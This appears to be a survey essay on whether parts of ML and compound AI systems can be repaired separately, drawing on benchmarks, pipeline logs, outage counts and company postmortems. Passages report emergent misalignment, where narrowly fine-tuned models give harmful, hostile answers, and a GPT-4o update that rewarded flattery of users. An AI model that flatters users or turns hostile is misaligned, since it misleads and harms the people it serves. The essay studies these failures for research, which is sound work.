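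Researchers can ensure that a failure has one cause by inserting the error themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after its makers inserted an error into each. In Su and colleagues' comparison, the best model identified the exact step containing the error in 72% of these runs, a far higher share than in the naturally occurring failures.

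Part of that difference may come from clues left by inserting the errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, where an agent plays text games, no reasoning appears after the inserted error, so choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. The benchmark also excludes the hard cases by design, much as the driving-simulator study excluded crashes in which several modules had erred.

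### Repairs to one prompt

A repair may work even when people disagree about what caused the failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to study how seven multi-agent frameworks handled more than 200 tasks, and identified 14 ways such systems fail. They then made single changes to ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the roles in a software company. Describing the roles more clearly raised its success rate by 9.4%, and adding a step that checked the product against the original request raised it by 15.6%.

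Both results support independent correction, since each change improved the whole system while the other agents stayed the same. However, both are average gains on one framework, which could hide tasks that the changes broke. The second change adds a check instead of repairing an existing component. Any future change to the other agents will have to work with that check, which could remain after it is no longer needed.

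Work on tools that rewrite prompts automatically suggests more directly that the prompts of connected components are not fully separable. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* describes TextGrad, in which a language model criticises the system's final answer. The program passes the criticism back through the components and rewrites each one's prompt. TextGrad handled each input to a component without regard to the others that arrived with it, an oversight that a later method, GASO, corrects. Another method, Trace, rewrites all the prompts in a single step, partly because imprecise criticism builds up as it passes from one component to the next.

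### Several services on one model

In all of these experiments, an engineer who changed one component left the others unchanged. This isn't possible when several components call the same model with different instructions and the engineer retrains that model. Drexler allowed for components to share a model when he wrote that one large model could fill every role in an open agency.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to complete programs with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which were unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with narrow training data, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of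 extreme sports.

Engineers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on called an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, adjusts a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights by training only 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. One such adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment, so a team cannot assume that a small update will have a small effect.

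*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to correct the model without retraining it. As it produced each answer, they shifted its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, higher than before the fine-tuning, but still left 24.2% and 20.8% of general answers misaligned. Engineers who checked only the honesty test would have missed the remaining misalignment.

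*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside the network. The researchers compared how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the narrow training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The two changes overlapped to a moderate to high degree, so training on one kind of answer had moved the model in a similar direction elsewhere. They also tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task just as well with less damage, but found no strong candidate.

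They also found that the harm was uneven across questions, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict how its answers to particular questions would score afterwards. If this holds for ordinary updates, a team could test the most vulnerable questions first. Other researchers have added a training penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from the original model's.

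All of these experiments used training data that most companies would never choose. They show that a narrow update can change unrelated behaviour, but not how often a well-meant update, such as teaching a model the shop's returns policy, does so. Still, if the shop's customer assistant and fraud reviewer share a model, an update meant for the assistant can change the reviewer even if the two never exchange messages, so the shop could hardly trace the change by reading the messages between its services.

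Adapters are a partial remedy. The shop can load the new adapter only when the assistant calls the model and leave the reviewer on the original weights. This separates the two services again, but gives the shop two versions of the model to test and maintain. The adapter may also change how the assistant answers questions unrelated to returns, even if it answers questions about returns perfectly.

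## Logs and outage records from systems in use

Researchers chose the updates in all of these experiments, often because they expected trouble. Engineers at a few companies have published counts from their own records of updates and failures in normal operation. These counts are a better guide to ordinary use, although each leaves out things the engineers could not record.

### Retraining and deployment at Google

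*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analyses the logs of 3,000 Google pipelines, which trained more than 450,000 models in about 130 days. Hundreds of teams ran the pipelines for products such as advertising, video recommendations and maps. All the pipelines used TFX, Google's standard set of pipeline steps, which logs every run of a step and every file the step reads or writes.

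The average pipeline was active for 36 days. Pipelines probably last longer, because the logs omit any activity before they began or after they ended. Training used less than a third of the computation, and the steps that analyse and check data and models used about 35%. The largest log contained nearly 7,000 runs and files. Because TFX records the links between them, an engineer can trace a model back to its data, which is hard to do in a pipeline jungle.

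Each pipeline trained an average of seven models a day, though most trained about one and 1.12% trained more than 100. The training code was the same as the previous model's 84.5% of the time, so the models often changed without any change to that code.

Most of these models were never deployed. Xin and colleagues give the share as three in four in one part of their paper and about 80% in another. A pipeline may not deploy a model because the model is no better than the current one, because it fails a check, or because the system limits how often new models can go out. About half the pipelines had steps that could block a model after finding errors in the data or poor results.

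Xin and colleagues found no simple explanation for why some runs led to a deployment and others did not. The code matched the previous model's in 83.8% of the runs that led to a deployment and 84.6% of those that did not, and the data had shifted by similar amounts in both groups. No single type of model explained the difference either. They also ruled out limits on how often models can be deployed, because the average model took 168 hours to train while deployments came about 40 hours apart. That argument is weak. By their own figures, a new model appeared about every 25 hours, so training runs must have overlapped, and models were finishing more often than they were deployed.

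The type of model was the best single predictor of whether a run would lead to a deployment, with 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A program that combined everything known before training started reached 80%, enough to save half the wasted computation without holding back any model that would have gone live. Xin and colleagues took this as a sign that several causes interact. The teams may often have known why they held a model back, but the researchers did not ask them.

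The 40 hours between deployments is the useful figure for entanglement. Suppose the shop's ranking model uses the outputs of three upstream models, and each gets a new version every 40 hours. The ranking model's inputs then change about every 13 hours, or about a dozen times a week. If the team judges a new ranking model by comparing this week's sales with last week's, those upstream changes can also affect the result. The team can avoid this by running the old and new ranking models side by side, since both then receive the same upstream changes.

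Xin and colleagues note that feeding one model's output into another was becoming more common, but they did not measure what happened to downstream models after an upstream deployment. Their logs therefore record only how often harm could have occurred at Google. The study also included only pipelines that had deployed at least one model, so it missed projects that failed completely, and the share of training that produces no deployed model is probably higher than 80%. The figures predate the spread of products built on hosted language models, whose developers may not train any models themselves.

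### Better models and better business at Booking.com

A deployment log does not show whether the new model was an improvement. The travel site Booking.com tests its models in randomised trials on its visitors. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) uses the results to compare gains in model performance with gains in business performance.

One study examined 23 cases in which a new model was tested against one that had already succeeded in an earlier trial. It compared the new model's improvement in score on past data with the change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book. For models that sort cases into two classes, the score was the probability of rating a random positive case above a random negative one. For models that rank items, it depended on how near the top the right item came.

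Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between gains in the model and gains for the business. A correlation of 1 would mean that business gains always rose in proportion to model gains. With only 23 cases, the usual 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so there may be a weak positive relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons, one of which is that successive models mostly agree. Motohashi's *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives an example in which the old model is right 80% of the time. The new model corrects half of the old one's errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases, so it is right 85% of the time. The two models differ in only 15% of cases, and the new model is wrong in a third of those. Most visitors would see no difference, which makes any effect on bookings small and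 hard to detect. Booking.com therefore runs the trial only on visitors for whom the models disagree.

Another reason is what Wu and colleagues call loss mismatch. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked more, presumably to compare them, but having so many near-identical choices put them off booking. The company also lost about 0.5% of conversions when it deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, so a more accurate model can reduce sales if it takes longer to respond. Some customers seemed to find very accurate predictions unsettling.

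These explanations were offered after the fact, and the correlation alone does not show how many of the 23 new models hurt the business. It does show that a component's own test was a poor guide to its value in the system, even at a company unusually careful about testing. However, the old models had all won an earlier trial, which left less room for improvement. A company replacing its first crude model might find that a better score brings more sales.

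The same paper also has evidence for improving a system step by step. Booking.com tested a series of changes to one recommendation product, and every version did significantly better than the first. Bernardi and colleagues chose this product to illustrate success, but it shows that successive changes can improve a product when engineers test each one on the whole system.

*Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) reports similar results from Booking.com, where engineers ran trials of production systems against simple substitutes. In most cases the substitute was not meaningfully worse, although the production systems had beaten such baselines when they were new. The engineers attribute this to models going stale. Other parts of the site may also have improved, leaving the models less to contribute, and a trial of one model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

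In *JourneyFormer* (2026), Airbnb's engineers describe trying to make a search-ranking model respond to guests' actions in real time. The change raised the model's score on past data but did not improve its results in live use. The model had learned to keep showing guests homes they had already looked at. Guests often book one of those homes, so the score went up, but they didn't need to be reminded of them.

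### Fifteen years of outages in one pipeline

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed outages from almost 15 years of one of Google's largest and oldest continuously running pipelines. For each outage, they asked whether the cause was specific to machine learning, and whether it came from the system being distributed, meaning spread across many computers that must work together.

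*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) attributes 60 of 96 outages to causes not specific to machine learning, leaving 36 (37.5%) with causes that were. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by a Google engineer, cites the same study but gives 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The figures may differ because some outages were hard to classify. Typical causes included scheduler errors and a program that joined data from several sources incorrectly.

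This is fairly strong evidence that entanglement through learned weights was not the main cause of outages in that pipeline. Engineers can repair a faulty scheduler without retraining anything. However, some ordinary software faults are among the problems Sculley and colleagues had in mind when they wrote about hidden debt. An incorrect join may produce no error message, and every model trained on the result will learn from it. McGlohon lists "unexpected / error-prone interactions between systems" among the things that usually go wrong, and describes these problems as not specific to machine learning. Components can therefore interfere with one another often, even if learning is seldom the cause.

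The records are also more likely to include failures that people notice quickly. Underwood (2021) later said that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to discover an incident. Huyen describes a company that bought a model to forecast demand for groceries. A year later, some products were expiring unsold and others were running out. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the forecasts became too bad to use. A slow decline like that may never appear in a list of outages.

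Papasian and Underwood worked in site reliability, the part of Google that keeps services running, and they classified failures in systems their colleagues ran. Site reliability engineers are probably more likely to hear about a crashed server than about a model that has become slightly worse at predicting clicks for new products. They may also stop investigating once they find a fault they can repair. If a bad release exposed a fragile dependency between two models, an engineer writing the report could reasonably blame either the release or the dependency.

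The outages date from before 2020, and Huyen predicted in 2022 that better tools would reduce the share caused by ordinary software. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) summarises two later counts, which suggest that such faults are still common. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 severe incidents in services that run AI models for customers. They traced 60% to the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 705 failures that users of openly available language models had reported, and attributed 45.7% to the users' environment and infrastructure. Neither count is comparable enough with Google's to show a trend.

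### 150 incidents in compound AI systems

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports from systems with several AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public issue trackers and postmortems of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex. The other 53 are anonymised company reports dated between January 2024 and December 2025. They sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes, grouped by the component boundary where each failure began.

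| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Out-of-date or mismatched document index (16) |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers based on irrelevant documents (12) |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool delaying everything else (10) |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries or loops (9) |
| Integration | 24 | Data changing type between components (8) |

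Some of these failures come from how learned components interact. A common kind of retriever uses a model to turn documents into vectors, which it stores in an index. It turns each question into a vector too and returns the documents with the closest vectors. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a newer model, but the system kept using the old model for questions, so the two sets of vectors were no longer comparable. The retriever kept returning documents, mostly irrelevant ones, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

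Engineers could not have replaced one half of that retriever without the other, so it was not separable. Still, the fault was easy to explain once somebody looked, and using the same model for both halves would fix it.

Many of the other failures also occur in ordinary software. The orchestration and integration failures, slow tools, and tools whose data format had changed account for 70 of the 150. In one case, a program kept retrying after a tool returned a malformed reply and ran up $2,400 in charges over a weekend.

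Paul and Nandy judged that 51% of the incidents were silent, meaning the system kept giving wrong answers while passing all its health checks. Silent incidents took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. If the same was true of Google's pipeline, outage records would leave out many of its failures.

Readers cannot check most of this because the paper does not list the incidents or link to them, even the 97 from public sources. Two researchers classified each report separately and reached high agreement (a score of 0.84), but only after two rounds of resolving their differences. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the company reports came from a few organisations.

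At least one incident cannot have happened as described. A number supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript program, failed a test for exact equality and caused 23% of results to disappear. But both languages normally store numbers in the same 64-bit format, which cannot distinguish those two values, so the test would have passed. Someone may have made a mistake in retelling a real incident, or the original engineers may have blamed the wrong thing.

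The taxonomy covers only incidents that involved at least two interacting AI components and had a documented root cause. For each incident, the researchers looked for the boundary at which it failed. The study therefore cannot show that failures usually arise at boundaries, because the researchers looked for nothing else. It also cannot show how often engineers fail to find a cause, because the researchers excluded those cases.

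Paul and Nandy tested remedies on a system they built, consisting of a query router, a retriever, a reranker, a language model, a program that runs tools and an orchestrator to coordinate them. They injected one fault for each of the 23 failure modes and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each remedy.

- **Isolation** gives each component its own memory, connections and allowance of calls to outside services. It reduced the share of simultaneous requests that a fault affected from 78% to 28%.
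- **Quality gates** check what passes between components. For example, a gate stops the system if the retrieved documents are not similar enough to the question. Gates caught 73% of the silent failures and added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request.
- **Circuit breakers** stop sending requests to a component that keeps failing and return a prepared reply instead. On average, a failure spread to 0.4 components instead of 3.8.

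Isolation here is narrower than separability. It stops one component from using up resources that the others need, but an isolated retriever can still pass the wrong documents to the language model. Quality gates do address that problem, but Paul and Nandy already knew about the faults, so the 73% probably overstates how many unfamiliar failures the gates would catch. Systems with at least three remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy concede that basic monitoring was a weak baseline, because most real teams would at least have their programs wait and retry.

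Paul and Nandy calibrated the gate's threshold, an average similarity of 0.62, for their own retriever, so it could also go out of date, as the shop's cut-off for reminder emails did. If a better retriever gives lower similarities for equally good documents, the gate may reject them until somebody resets the threshold.

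## Incident reports and hosted models that change

Counts such as Paul and Nandy's give each incident one line in a table. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose language models are among the most widely used, have published longer accounts of a few of their own failures, with dates, causes and repairs. These accounts can show that a kind of failure happens and how engineers found it, but not how often it happens, because a company usually writes one only after many customers have complained and its engineers have found an explanation. The company is also the only source for most of the facts.

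### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them in one model and test it before release.

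The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, the memory of a user's earlier conversations and the freshness of the data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

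As an invented example, suppose the existing signals score an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals narrows the gap by 0.2. The honest answer still scores 0.1 higher if only one new signal is added, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher if both are. Removing either new signal would make the honest answer score higher again.

OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But no test measured flattery, and the live comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

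The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI reversed the increase in flattery within days by withdrawing the whole GPT-4o update, including any changes that were improvements. It did not report retraining the model with each change left out in turn, so its explanation of how the changes interacted remains a plausible guess. In its post, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 and described trouble with only one. But five is too few to estimate how often updates fail, and the same tests could have missed a milder increase in flattery.

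### Goblins

A year later, the company traced a much less serious fault in more detail. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The habit was more obvious in GPT-5.4, and this time the engineers linked it to one of the personalities that ChatGPT let users choose. The personality, called Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its answers therefore mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often, on average, as the rest.

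OpenAI had trained the model to adopt that personality using a reward signal for playful language. Its engineers compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and found that the signal tended to favour answers that mentioned them in 76.2% of the data sets they checked. The signal applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if the rate doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand answers with the instructions, it might double from 0.1 to 0.2 without them.

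The engineers think that the habit then fed on itself. They had included some of the model's own answers in later training data, and a search of the data for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

Unlike the researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code, OpenAI made an ordinary, well-meant change to one personality. The change also altered the other personalities, which share the same weights. The evidence for the cause is good but indirect, because OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the reward signal to see whether the goblins still appeared.

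Fixing the fault took longer than diagnosing it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees testing it in Codex, the company's programming tool, immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning them. The effects of a faulty reward signal can persist after the signal is removed, because they are already in models and training data.

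### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two accounts of overlapping faults. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers the computers and code that run the company's Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers Claude Code, a programming tool built around the models, and two related products.

| Change | Introduced | Fix or reversal | Harm |
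|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Worse answers |
| Wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code |
| New code for choosing the next word | 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | Likeliest word sometimes missing |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less capable answers |
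| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

The routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until 29 August 2025, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. The change raised the share to 16% on 31 August. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next message, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

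The fault in choosing words came from removing an old workaround. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a program picks from the most likely ones. Some of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and some used 32-bit numbers, so parts of the program could get different answers for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped altogether. In December 2024 engineers added the workaround for one case of this problem. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens.

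The faulty component was ordinary code with a correct answer for every input, but the bug was still hard to analyse. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could change depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use. It advised customers that this might slightly change which words the model considered, and that they might want to adjust their cut-off for excluding unlikely words. The repair could therefore change the best setting in programs that Anthropic did not own.

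Because the faults overlapped, the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Between 25 August and 2 September, users had different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of computer. An engineer who had fixed only the routing would have kept receiving complaints and might have concluded that the fix had failed. Anthropic's public notes, collected in *Model output quality* (2025), show how the diagnosis changed. On 9 September the company reported that it had repaired two faults. Three days later it added that one of them also affected another model, and its final account on 17 September described three faults.

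Anthropic gives other reasons for the delay. Its tests did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, much as the modules of the simulated car compensated for one another's errors. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company also had no good way to match complaints with recent changes, so when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. It said detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs.

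The 2026 faults overlapped in a similar way. Anthropic changed the default reasoning deliberately. Internal tests had found slightly less capable answers but much shorter waits, and Anthropic wrongly expected users to prefer this. The change to idle sessions was meant to save time and money by discarding Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug discarded it again at every later step, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes caused a seemingly unrelated complaint, that some customers were running through their usage allowances unusually fast.

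The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most sessions, made it harder to reproduce inside Anthropic. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Engineers later asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code to read, and Opus 4.6 did not.

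The instruction to write less is the clearest case of a correction that reached models it was not meant for. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than earlier models, so engineers told it to keep text between its actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of tests found no harm. But the instruction also went to the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. When users complained about quality, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed that the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. The company has since decided to send model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for, and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately.

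Engineers repaired all six faults without retraining a model, which supports the claim that people can correct components one at a time. The boundary around Claude Code also contained the three faults of 2026, which did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. The failures were in diagnosis, mostly of faults in ordinary code, settings and written instructions.

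### Services that change without notice

A company that builds on somebody else's model has even less information, because it cannot see the model or the list of recent changes. The model's owner usually knows who its customers are, unlike the owner of a model with undeclared consumers, but does not know which features of the answers the customers' programs rely on.

The problem is older than chatbots. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) repeatedly sent the same photographs to image-labelling services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft during an 11-month study. They called the services A, B and C without identifying them. Most labels stayed the same, but service A's top label changed for 16.19% of one set of 1,650 photographs and 5.85% of another set of 5,000. Two of the services also changed their use of capital letters, which can break a program that looks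 for "dog" and receives "Dog". The group found that the companies did not effectively communicate such changes.

Replacing one service with another would have been much more disruptive. All three services agreed on the top label for only 2.73% of the smaller image set and 4.68% of the larger. For one picture of food on a table, the top labels were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon". The comparison counted "car" and "automobile" as different, so it exaggerates how much the services disagreed in meaning, though not necessarily the trouble for a program that matches exact words. Cummaudo and colleagues recommended that companies let customers request the model as it stood on a given date, so that an application would use the same model in production as in testing.

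### What changed in GPT-4

By 2023 OpenAI offered dated versions of its models, which researchers could compare. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 the same questions. One set asked the models to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to four, because the June version ignored the instruction to reason and answered only yes or no.

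Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had originally asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The reply also tested 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". It concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the guess had changed.

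The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers are not prime, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The March model did much better than that. This result and the reply's may be compatible, because the two tests used different numbers. The reply's test excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five non-primes are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that made a few simple checks and then guessed "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' test and badly on the reply's.

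The reply's main point still holds after the revision. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies do not repeat for an update. Fine-tuning then affects when the model uses those abilities, so an ability may still be there but need a different prompt to bring it out. In the study's programming test, for example, the June version of GPT-4 put extra text around its code, and the test counted any answer that would not run unedited as a failure. A person reading the answer could ignore the extra text, but a program that ran it directly would stop working. The reply accepts this and warns that such changes make it hard to build reliable products on hosted models.

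Both sides could therefore be right about GPT-4 while disagreeing about whether it had got worse. James Zou, one of the study's three researchers, told Scientific American that this is very difficult to say in general. For a downstream component, the useful measure is how many answers changed. On a task that involved counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. Random variation probably explains little of that difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when the 2023 study asked the same version the same questions again, the answers disagreed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

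The study's tasks may make change look more common than it was. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, that followed ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts of less than 5%. Newer models still show larger shifts, at least in some kinds of behaviour. The 2026 paper on drift describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

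### Pinned versions and forced moves

Customers can avoid many of these changes by pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can switch to a newer version. A program pinned to the March version of GPT-4 would not have received the June version's four-character answers.

Pinning a model version fixes the weights but not the infrastructure that serves them. In August 2025, a customer who had pinned a version of Sonnet 4 could still have had a request sent to the wrong server.

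Pinning a version is also temporary, because providers retire old versions. In 2023, according to the reply about GPT-4, OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) covers five models that OpenAI had released over 18 months. OpenAI had already scheduled four of them for retirement in 2024. A customer who waits until the last moment to switch gets every change since the pinned version at once, and has the same trouble telling their effects apart as OpenAI had with its April update.

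Ma and colleagues measured how such moves could affect accuracy. They had the five models identify toxic comments in two collections of text, using four prompts, and treated every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 resulting comparisons, and in most of those it fell by more than five percentage points. This is not an estimate of how often real updates do harm, because few customers would make some of the moves, and the study covers one kind of task and one family of models.

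One of the moves was compulsory. OpenAI was about to retire a model called text-davinci-003 and offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in its place. On a collection of public comments, the best prompt for the old model, a detailed description of toxicity, was 93.8% accurate. With the new model, the same prompt was 73.3% accurate. Another of the four prompts, which gave two worked examples, did better, at 82.0%. This is close to the test for separability, and changing the prompt recovered 8.7 of the 20.5 points lost. The old prompt had been fitted to the old model, and the new model was also worse at the job, at least with any of these prompts. (Neither was impressive on this measure. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been 95.9% accurate.)

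An update could also improve accuracy with one prompt and reduce it with another on the same task. When OpenAI switched the general name gpt-3.5-turbo from its March 2023 version to its June version, accuracy with the simplest prompt fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy with the worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that customers adapt regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. In ordinary software, one failed test indicates a bug. But 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong across the model updates, too many for a customer to investigate each one. Average accuracy over all the data, however, would miss losses like the one on reviews of comedies. In a collection of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the newly wrong answers concerned toxic discussions,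 which made up only 42.5% of the total. The group therefore proposes testing meaningful slices of the data, such as abuse about politics, and raising an alarm when accuracy in a slice falls by more than a set amount.

Checking only the answers the model was unsure of might save work, but it can miss new errors. Ma and colleagues tried this by asking each question 20 times and seeing how much the answers varied. In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the answers did not vary at all.

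The shop could build such a test for its customer assistant from a few hundred past questions, grouped by subject, with an agreed answer to each. It would have to do this itself, because the provider does not know what the shop considers a good answer about refunds. Having few questions on each subject limits what the test can detect. If the assistant gets 90 of 100 refund questions right, its accuracy on all such questions could easily be 87% or 93%. An alarm set at a three-point drop would therefore often be false, and one set at ten points would miss most of the changes that Ma and colleagues counted.

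## What practitioners say and what their code shows

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which of their failures to write about. Researchers can avoid that bias by questioning engineers at many companies or by reading code comments. Both methods reach ordinary teams whose problems never become public, though neither was designed to count cases of entanglement.

### Interviews and surveys

For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Amershi, Begel and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft, most of them senior, who worked on products such as search, speech and advertising. They then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of the company's AI mailing lists, and 551 (about 13%) replied. From the answers and conversations with experts in the company, they identified three ways machine learning differs from earlier software: data take more work to manage than code, adapting a model takes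 skills that many software teams lack, and models are hard to keep separate as modules. The last of these is entanglement, which they say can arise even when separate teams keep their code apart.

Amershi and colleagues do not say how many people raised this third difference. They sorted the challenges that respondents described in their own words into a ranking of 11, and entanglement is not on it. Managing data came first at every level of experience. The closest heading, integrating AI into larger systems, came up 62% less often among the most experienced third of respondents than among the least experienced. Complaints about changing, evaluating and deploying models were nearly four times as common in the most experienced group. If an engineer's update disrupted another team's model, the problem could have fallen under either heading.

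The warning about entanglement may also draw on the researchers' own earlier work. Nushi and Kamar, who had run the captioning experiment two years before, were both in the group, and the paper cites that experiment and the 2015 Google paper when it introduces the idea. One of the paper's examples is now dated. Amershi and colleagues wrote that engineers could not yet combine a model of English with a separate model for ordering pizza unless they trained the two together. A single general-purpose model can now do both jobs from written instructions, so engineers no longer need to combine two models.

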